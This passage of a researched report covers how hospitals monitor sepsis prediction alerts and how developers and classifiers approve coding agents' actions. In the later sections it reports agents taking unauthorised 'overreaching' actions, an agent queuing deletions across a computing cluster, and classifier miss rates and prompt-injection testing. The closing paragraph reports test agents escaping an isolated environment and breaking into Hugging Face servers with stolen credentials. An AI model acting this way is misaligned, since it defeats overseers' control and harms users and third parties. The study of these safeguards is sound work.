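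The patient-level method overstates the model's performance because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For a patient who develops sepsis, it ignores false alarms long before onset. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave within hours, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them. The hourly method is closer to how clinicians experience the alerts, although its result depends on the chosen time window. Wong and colleagues obtained higher prediction-level AUCs in 2026, from 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, but their sites had tuned the model. They also pooled predictions from all stages of the stay, so high scores early in the stay, when sepsis is most common, could have raised the AUC.

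Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce alert fatigue. In the Boston data, muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 0.53. A false alarm on admission can mute a correct one a few hours later, when the patient is deteriorating. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the model with the muting in place.

### TREWS and COMPOSER

A validation study measures how accurate the score is. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers also have to study how clinicians respond to the alert, as they did for two systems developed at universities.

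The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, asks a doctor or other qualified clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The adjusted in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

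All of these patients had an alert, so the study estimates the benefit of a prompt response rather than of having the system. The clinicians also decided which alerts to confirm. They may have confirmed faster when the signs were clear or the ward was quiet, and either condition could itself improve survival. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but could not adjust for everything a clinician saw at the bedside.

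COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, sends its alerts to nurses. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes its reject option, which is triggered by unfamiliar data rather than low confidence. The system compares each patient's data with the training data and, if they differ too much, labels the case "indeterminate" and withholds a score.

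*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how San Diego introduced the system in two emergency departments. Doctors there may have 15 to 20 patients each and open any one chart less often than nurses do. When a nurse opens a flagged patient's chart, the alert shows the main reasons for the score, and the nurse chooses one of three answers: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". Before the launch, doctors reviewed the model's output while it ran silently, and nurses helped to redesign the alert.

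The system produced 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses left about 6% unanswered and chose to notify a doctor for more than half. The response rate held steady for five months, but that is too short to show much about fatigue over years.

The researchers compared 1,152 sepsis patients from after the launch with 5,065 from before it. They used a statistical model of earlier trends to predict what would have happened without the alert.

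| Outcome | Before | Predicted without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received all recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |

The 1.9-point reduction in deaths corresponds to 22 lives in five months. But more than half of it comes from the prediction that deaths would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. The raw fall from 10.3% to 9.5% could easily be due to chance, so the result depends on that prediction. It may be right, since the alert launched in December and sepsis deaths rise in winter.

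The size of the effect is also hard to explain by the alerts alone. In earlier tests, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct. If that held in practice, the system correctly flagged about 225 patients in five months, of whom about 26 would have died at the predicted rate. To account for the whole effect, the alerts would have had to prevent most of those deaths. The number of expected deaths may have been higher, since flagged patients may have been sicker than average, and Boussina and colleagues suggest that the project made staff more aware of sepsis in general. The improvement in recommended care is easier to believe, because it doesn't depend on a predicted change and more directly reflects what staff did. There was no comparison hospital, deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites, and the researchers did not measure harm from unnecessary antibiotics.

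A strong response procedure may help even with a vendor's standard score. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey connected Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts general decline and not sepsis specifically, to its rapid response teams. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the share of high-risk patients' stays with a visit from these teams rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. The adjusted effect is about one death avoided for every four additional stays with a visit, which is a very large benefit. Earlier visits and other changes in care during the same period may each explain some of it. A trial that introduced the alert at randomly chosen hospitals first would help separate their effects.

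### Monitoring step by step

A hospital that has installed an alert can monitor it in stages, beginning with the information that arrives soonest.

**Inputs.** The hospital checks whether incoming data still resemble the model's training data. San Diego's dashboard tracks the median of every input and compares it with upper and lower limits from the training data. If a laboratory starts to report a result under a new code, for example, the model may stop receiving that input, and the dashboard can show this within days. Stable medians don't guarantee accuracy, however, because the relation between fever and sepsis can change while the median temperature stays the same.

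The hospital counts alerts per patient and records how staff respond. A sudden rise in alerts can mean that more patients have sepsis, that the inputs have changed or that the model no longer fits the hospital's patients. The count alone cannot show which of these happened, but a rise gives the hospital reason to investigate.

**Outcomes.** Calculating sensitivity and PPV requires deciding which patients had sepsis. San Diego's definition includes at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so nobody can classify a case on the day of the alert. Boussina and colleagues calculate both measures biweekly.

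**Control charts.** A control chart is a graph of a measure over time with limits that show how much it would normally vary by chance. For a sensitivity of p and n confirmed cases a month, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 80% and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points. Control charts commonly set limits three standard errors from the expected value, so the lower limit here is 63%. If the true sensitivity falls to 70%, a month's figure has about a 14% chance of falling below that limit. The hospital would wait seven months on average for a signal, while the model missed five more cases a month than before.

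The hospital could move the limit closer, at the cost of more false alarms about the model. A better option is a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each month alone:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (80 − xₜ) − 5)

Here xₜ is the month's sensitivity in per cent, and the 5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. If the sensitivity falls to 70%, the sum grows by about 5 points a month. A hospital that investigates when the sum passes 15 would detect the fall in about four months on average, and false alarms would be many years apart.

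More cases also make the estimate more precise. San Diego's two departments had about 111 patients with sepsis every two weeks, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points. The PPV is easier to estimate because every alert contributes to it. With 235 alerts a month and a PPV of 20%, the standard error is 2.6 points. But the PPV also falls when fewer patients have sepsis, even if the model is unchanged, so the hospital has to interpret it together with the base rate.

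The hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each monitoring result. It might investigate after one warning sign, change the alert's threshold after a confirmed decline in performance, and suspend the alert if it is clearly distracting staff. San Diego has a written plan to retrain the model if performance falls below set limits, which had not happened by the time of the 2024 paper. Retraining takes time, so the plan also needs to name someone who can switch off the alert immediately and describe how staff will screen for sepsis without it.

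### When Michigan switched the alert off

Singh chaired the committee that oversaw Michigan Medicine's machine learning tools. The hospital suspended the Epic alert in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was producing spurious alerts.

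Other hospitals had a similar surge. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled, a change that a hospital monitoring only total alerts would have underestimated.

Some of the alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But they were of little use, since antibiotics do not work against a virus and staff already knew that these patients were seriously ill. A hospital can therefore have good reason to suspend an alert before anyone has shown that its accuracy has declined.

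Suspending an alert also removes whatever benefit it provided. At Michigan that benefit was probably small, because the model had flagged few patients whom clinicians had overlooked. A hospital whose alert saved as many lives as the San Diego estimate suggests would lose much more, and would need a substitute, such as regular screening by nurses, before switching the alert off.

### How treatment distorts the results

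The better an alert works, the harder it can be to measure its accuracy. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without an alert. The model flags 80 of them, along with 320 who would not, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 20%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early, and 30 of the 80 never develop the organ damage that the definition of sepsis requires.

The hospital's records now contain only 70 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 50. Its measured sensitivity is 50/70, or 71%, and its measured PPV is 50/400, or 12.5%. The 30 patients who benefited most from early treatment appear as false alarms. A monitoring rule could then trigger retraining, and a model trained on these records would learn that such patients are at low risk and might stop flagging them.

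Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under the usual definition of sepsis, a patient counts as infected only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who would have recovered anyway, and if the patient also has signs of organ trouble, the false alarm is counted as a confirmed case. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, but this is only partly reassuring because the sites had already been using alerts from version 1.

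The same effect may have influenced the death rate in San Diego. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 afterwards, a rise of 11%. If the alert led doctors to treat more patients with mild infections, these patients would have lowered the average death rate even if the alert saved no lives. This is only a possibility, because winter could also explain the rise and the recorded severity of illness was similar in both periods.

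There is no standard solution. A hospital can run a new model silently before launch, as San Diego did, which gives a baseline unaffected by the alerts but does not measure later drift. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital could also withhold alerts for a small random sample of patients, which would give the clearest answer but is hard to justify if the alert works. A more practical option is for doctors to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged records and judge which patients were developing sepsis when the score was calculated. This takes time, and reviewers who can see the alert or the treatment may be influenced by it.

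### When a sepsis alert is a medical device

In the US, hospitals have had much of the responsibility for this monitoring. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information and make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

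A complex model that issues urgent alerts fits this last condition poorly, because a nurse has neither the time nor the means to check its reasoning. In 2022 the FDA published guidance whose examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. FDA guidance states the agency's view but is not legally binding. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation.

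Hospitals nevertheless used sepsis alerts for years without FDA clearance. In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026), which sells the technology behind TREWS, announced that its product was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. The company says the FDA had not previously overseen such tools. It has a commercial interest in distinguishing itself from competitors, but if its product was the first, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's model without clearance.

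This kind of clearance, known as 510(k), means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it does not require a randomised trial. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats a statement from Johns Hopkins that the tool has reduced deaths by nearly 20%. This is close to the relative reduction in the five-hospital study, which compared prompt responses to alerts with slower ones, rather than hospitals that had the tool with hospitals that did not. In September, Bayesian Health announced that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, had approved an additional payment for the device. The payment gives hospitals a financial reason to adopt a cleared product, but does not by itself establish that the product is accurate on their own patients.

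### Planned changes and performance in use

A cleared model creates a regulatory problem when it needs an update, since a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to agree on future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

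- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on new data or tuning for a particular hospital;
- a protocol for making and testing them, with performance criteria that an update must meet;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that complies with it without a new submission. This suits sepsis models, which may need local tuning, and mammography software, where a new version can change which patients get a second reading. San Diego uses the same name for its retraining plan, but a hospital's internal plan does not carry FDA authorisation.

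A change control plan governs what happens once someone has decided to update the model, but it does not ensure that anyone notices when an update is needed. On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked which measures and data sources people used, what should trigger a closer evaluation, how organisations responded to a decline and how users' behaviour affected results. The request created no new duties. A hospital faces much the same questions with a sepsis alert, including how treatment affects the outcome data.

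### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Regulators also learn about faulty devices through recalls and reports of harm. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This suggests that testing with patients before release might have exposed some of the faults, but it does not prove that trials would have prevented the recalls, because devices with and without trials can differ in other ways.

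A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety, because manufacturers recall a device after someone identifies a defect, and drift may reduce accuracy at one hospital while the software still works as designed.

Reports of harm have a similar weakness. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, analysed reports made to the FDA's adverse-event database between 2010 and 2023 and found that nearly all those about AI devices concerned a handful of products. They argue that the database is poorly suited to problems such as drift, because it collects accounts of individual events. A clinician can report a device that breaks or gives an absurd reading, but has little reason to suspect the software when a patient with sepsis gets worse without an alert. Researchers found Michigan's 1,709 unflagged cases by comparing the scores with the outcomes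 of every hospitalisation, including those without an alert.

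## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and use online services. It can delete a database or publish a password within seconds, so a common safeguard is to have it ask a person before it acts. A coding agent can ask a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, whereas the sepsis alert in San Diego reached each nurse less than twice a month. Almost all of the agent's requests are harmless.

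### From a proposed command to a decision

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The process has five steps:

1. The user describes a task, and the model proposes an action, such as a command to delete old files.
2. The program that connects the model to the computer compares the action with the user's permission rules.
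3. If no rule covers the action, the program pauses and shows it to the user.
4. The user approves the action, rejects it or tells the program not to ask about such commands again.
5. The program carries out an approved action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one.

Constant prompts cause approval fatigue, and developers can reduce them in several ways. One is an allow-list, which names commands that may run without a prompt. A narrow rule, such as one for a code formatter, carries little risk. A rule that covers every Python command permits almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere.

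A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. It limits the damage from a bad command even if nobody notices it. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users can also switch off all approval prompts, but that option provides no protection.

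In automated approval, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such model, a classifier. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, since developers can review and undo the edits later. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, against the user's instructions and a list of more than twenty rules. It does not see the agent's own explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the program stops the agent and asks the user to intervene.

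The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and biased towards blocking, and the second is slower and rechecks only what the first flagged.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 "overreaching" actions were dangerous steps that agents used by Anthropic staff had taken without the user's authorisation. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is roughly 9% to 30%.

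As with sepsis alerts, most blocks will be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than one block in five is correct. But a false block usually only makes the agent try once more, whereas a false sepsis alert takes up a nurse's attention.

### What developers approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, which is more informative because it suggests that they do read what the agent shows them when there is something to decide. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of judgement.

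Many developers also change their settings to reduce or remove prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. It does not say whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off.

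A fair evaluation of automated approval therefore has to compare it with what developers actually do. A careful person who reads every command is a much stronger baseline than a tired reviewer or a rule that approves everything.

### A planted-error test with 1,053 people

Anthropic made this comparison in a planted-error test published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The researchers then gave the same commands to the classifier.

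| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates come from different people at different points in a session, not from the same people as they tired. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, that difference between testers explains part of the decline.

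Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it makes the product and published the result in the announcement that made automated approval the default. The testers were working on somebody else's project, with nothing of their own at risk. Developers protecting their own data would probably look harder, although they would also have formed habits over months of approving actions. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of any particular team's catch rate. Still, the gap is so wide that developers could do four times as well as the testers and stop only 54%.

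More seriously, the study could not measure the false override rate because, like the experiment with teachers, it contained only errors. The classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in the earlier evaluation, which can serve as an estimate if the updated version behaves similarly. Users reject 3% of prompts in normal work, so they wrongly reject at most 3% of all prompts.

Evidence from real sessions is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they are not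 rates of harm in ordinary use.

Two outside organisations tested the classifier against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the classifier on, but only 0.09% succeeded with the models' permission checks switched off, so the classifier could have made little difference in that test.

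### What two checks catch together

One compromise is to keep both the classifier and the person. The value of the second check depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Anthropic did not report this directly, but readers can calculate it from the counts it published.

Testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier also stopped, or 15%. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, they stopped only six, or 5%. If the two checks had been independent, together they would have stopped:

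1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) = 90.5%

Together, the classifier and the testers stopped (937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6% of the commands. Because the classifier catches so much by itself, this is only slightly below the rate we would expect if the two checks failed independently. If they had, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but they stopped only six. A shortfall this large would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.01, if we treat each command as separate evidence), so the two checks tend to miss the same commands.

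The likely reason is that some dangerous commands look harmless to everyone. Fatigue explains the pattern less well, because tired testers would miss easy commands as well as hard ones, and the classifier's catch rate did not change over a session.

The same problem affects any series of checks. A safety plan that multiplies two miss rates, say 11% and 86%, assumes that the checks fail independently. If they tend to miss the same cases, the plan overstates the protection. The error grows with better reviewers. Suppose a classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, and a person catches 60% of all dangerous commands but only 30% of those the classifier misses. Multiplying the overall miss rates suggests that 4.4% of dangerous commands get past both checks, but the true figure is 7.7%.

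Developers working on their own projects might share fewer of the classifier's misses. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users know what they meant to permit. This is the main information that a person can add, and the experiment excluded it by using paid testers on unfamiliar projects.

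### Why people miss rare dangers

In reviewing permission prompts, as in baggage screening and mammography, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have long studied this low base-rate effect, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed.

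Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from other objects) from the criterion (how much evidence the person needs before reporting one). Rarity barely affected sensitivity (g = 0.13, not clearly different from zero) but shifted the criterion strongly towards reporting no target (g = −1.80). Smaller studies found larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

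People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. When about 2% of X-ray images contain a target, people look at fewer objects and answer "absent" faster, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Training does not remove the effect, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

The testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits this research, because each harmless prompt gives a person more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. However, boredom would produce the same decline, and reading a command is a different task from searching an image. If the effect does carry over to commands, a person who reviews only what a classifier has allowed might become even less attentive, because they would see fewer dangerous commands. The classifier in Anthropic's test let through 11% of the dangerous commands,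 so such a reviewer would see them about one-ninth as often.

Most remedies for missing rare targets have failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experiments that tried slowing responses, pairing searchers and other changes. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved the detection of rare ones, but they also increased false alarms.

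Airports use a related method, threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, a bomb or another threat to the image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the machine immediately reveals that the threat was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the inserted images make threats more frequent and give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Airports also use the images to measure screeners' catch rates continuously, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

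*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that give the method qualified support. In one, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared on 10% of 250 ordinary screens. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that always contained a T and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms stayed rare. But the extra screens raised the share of all screens with a T from 10% to 25%. No airport or software company could insert false threats at that rate without badly slowing the work.

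In a second experiment, students searched for two different letters and improved mainly on the one that the inserted screens showed more often. A company that plants only commands that delete files may therefore do little to help its developers notice a command that leaks data. Becker and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that the benefit of the inserted screens comes from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

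Feedback can do harm. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in experiments that gave feedback after every image, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Threat image projection avoids this by giving feedback only on the planted images. The method has less support in medicine, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening.

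Software companies could easily adapt the method, since Anthropic's study has already demonstrated a harmless way to plant a command. A team whose true catch rate is near 14% would need about 45 planted commands to measure it to within ten percentage points. Ten developers who each saw one a day would see that many within a week. Airports routinely run such tests, but nobody appears to have published results from developers working on their own code.

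### Defects that pass the tests

Besides stopping dangerous commands, a developer has to decide whether the finished code is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the other. The silent defect passed the automatic checks, while the visible failure made them fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

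Participants readily noticed the visible failures and could not finish a task until the checks passed, but they fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

| Silent defects | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 | 39% |
| First round | 10 of 36 | 28% |
| Second round | 18 of 35 | 51% |
| Directly after a visible failure | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 | 9% |

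Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, which may explain the improvement. Practice may explain it too.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example could not expose this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have. Many participants reran supplied examples or asked the agent to check its own work.

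In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time was a better sign. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people.

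The last two rows of the table suggest that a failure makes people alert and a single success relaxes them again. This would fit both the low base-rate effect and the complacency of the safety driver in Tempe. But the last row comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. The share of participants who fixed the defect also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

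### From approving steps to reviewing plans and interrupting

Developers who work with agents every day have moved away from checking each step. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. They describe four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits beforehand, such as a list of files the agent must never delete;
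- planning the task together with the agent;
- watching the agent while it works;
- reviewing the result afterwards.

The developers rarely watched the agent work. They preferred to break a task into small pieces and review each result, and they took shortcuts when there was too much code to read. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming it had followed the plan. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although every silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment had passed its tests. How closely they reviewed the code depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line that belonged to a larger system, while others let the agent run freely on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so developers at other companies may work differently.

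Reviewing plans lets a person make fewer decisions and make them earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents and found that the original error typically appeared 18% of the way through, long before anyone could see its effects. However, only 37 of the 95 errors arose while the task was being set up or planned, and 34 arose while an agent was carrying out a step. Even a perfect review of the plan would therefore have missed most of them. An AI model classified the errors, and most of the runs involved answering questions rather than writing software, so these proportions are only a rough guide to coding.

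Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. Other explanations are possible and less reassuring. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and someone who has approved each step has less reason to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures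 don't measure how often an interruption prevented harm.

A person can interrupt an agent that spends twenty minutes on the wrong design, but not in time to stop a command that wipes a database in a second. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where human involvement might matter more.

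Anthropic argues on this basis that rules should not require people to approve every action, since this adds friction without necessarily improving safety. Such rules would slow down a product the company sells, but its argument is consistent with the research on rare targets, which Anthropic had no part in.

### How much review a reliability target requires

Instead of approving everything, an organisation can send only the doubtful cases to a person. *READY or Not* works out how many cases that would be. Its authors tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and cases below a cut-off went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

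R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those cases that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that are correct after review. The researchers chose each cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if its lower 95% confidence bound reached the target.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could qualify only by sending every case to a person. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems had to send more than 90% of cases.

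No human reviewed the cases behind these results. The researchers instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, which coding studies give good reason to doubt. They also calculated how far this figure could fall before each system stopped qualifying. For Sonnet 5, the limit was 67.7%.

We can convert that limit into a catch rate. If Sonnet 5 was right in 72.5% of all test cases, it was right in about 46% of those it sent for review. A reviewer who never changed a correct answer to a wrong one would have to fix about 40% of the errors to reach 67.7% accuracy on those cases, and about 80% to reach the assumed 90%. For comparison, Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Dissanayake's participants fixed 39% of silent defects. Clinicians who know they are reading doubtful cases may do much better, since more than half of the answers they see would be wrong.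 An organisation should still measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it relies on such a calculation.

### Which actions a person should still approve

Poor results on routine prompts do not justify removing people from decisions that could cause great and lasting damage. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to the production systems that customers depend on. Its engineers had earlier conceded that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

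A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands may be acceptable when the worst outcome is an hour of lost work, but it is a poor sole defence for a customer database. One of Anthropic's agents tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier caught it, but a company would not want to rely on the classifier every time.

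Asking for approval of only selected actions also helps people pay attention to each request. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked about those alone would prompt a person eight times in 1,000 actions. If one of the eight were a mistake, the person would be looking for one mistake in eight prompts instead of one in 1,000, and would have time to read each request properly. The estimate relies on a model's classification of individual actions, so the true share could differ, but it would have to be many times higher before the prompts became routine again.

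The owner of a system may also have information that the model lacks, as the call screeners in Allegheny County did. For example, the owner may know that a backup failed last night or that a colleague is using the same files. The owner can also be held responsible for the decision, although this is fair only if the approval prompt explains the action well enough to judge it. A person who sees only a plausible suggestion may accept it, like the teachers who let an AI's wrong grade stand.

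The strongest objection is that something has to decide which actions are high-stakes, and if it misses one, no person reviews that action. Fixed rules are safer for this than case-by-case judgement by a model. Anthropic's software applies such a rule to sending code or secrets outside the organisation. Its classifier is designed to always refuse, so a user who wants to do this must leave automated mode or run the command personally. A company could add its own list of databases, payment systems and shared servers, and withhold the agent's access to them until a named person grants it for one task. The company would still need to test how often that person catches bad requests, by planting some that resemble the mistakes it most fears.

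## Internal controls and outside review at OpenAI and Anthropic

Users can protect their own projects by approving a coding agent's actions, but the companies that build the agents need safeguards earlier, because a model can do harm during training or testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and looked there for information they needed for their task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

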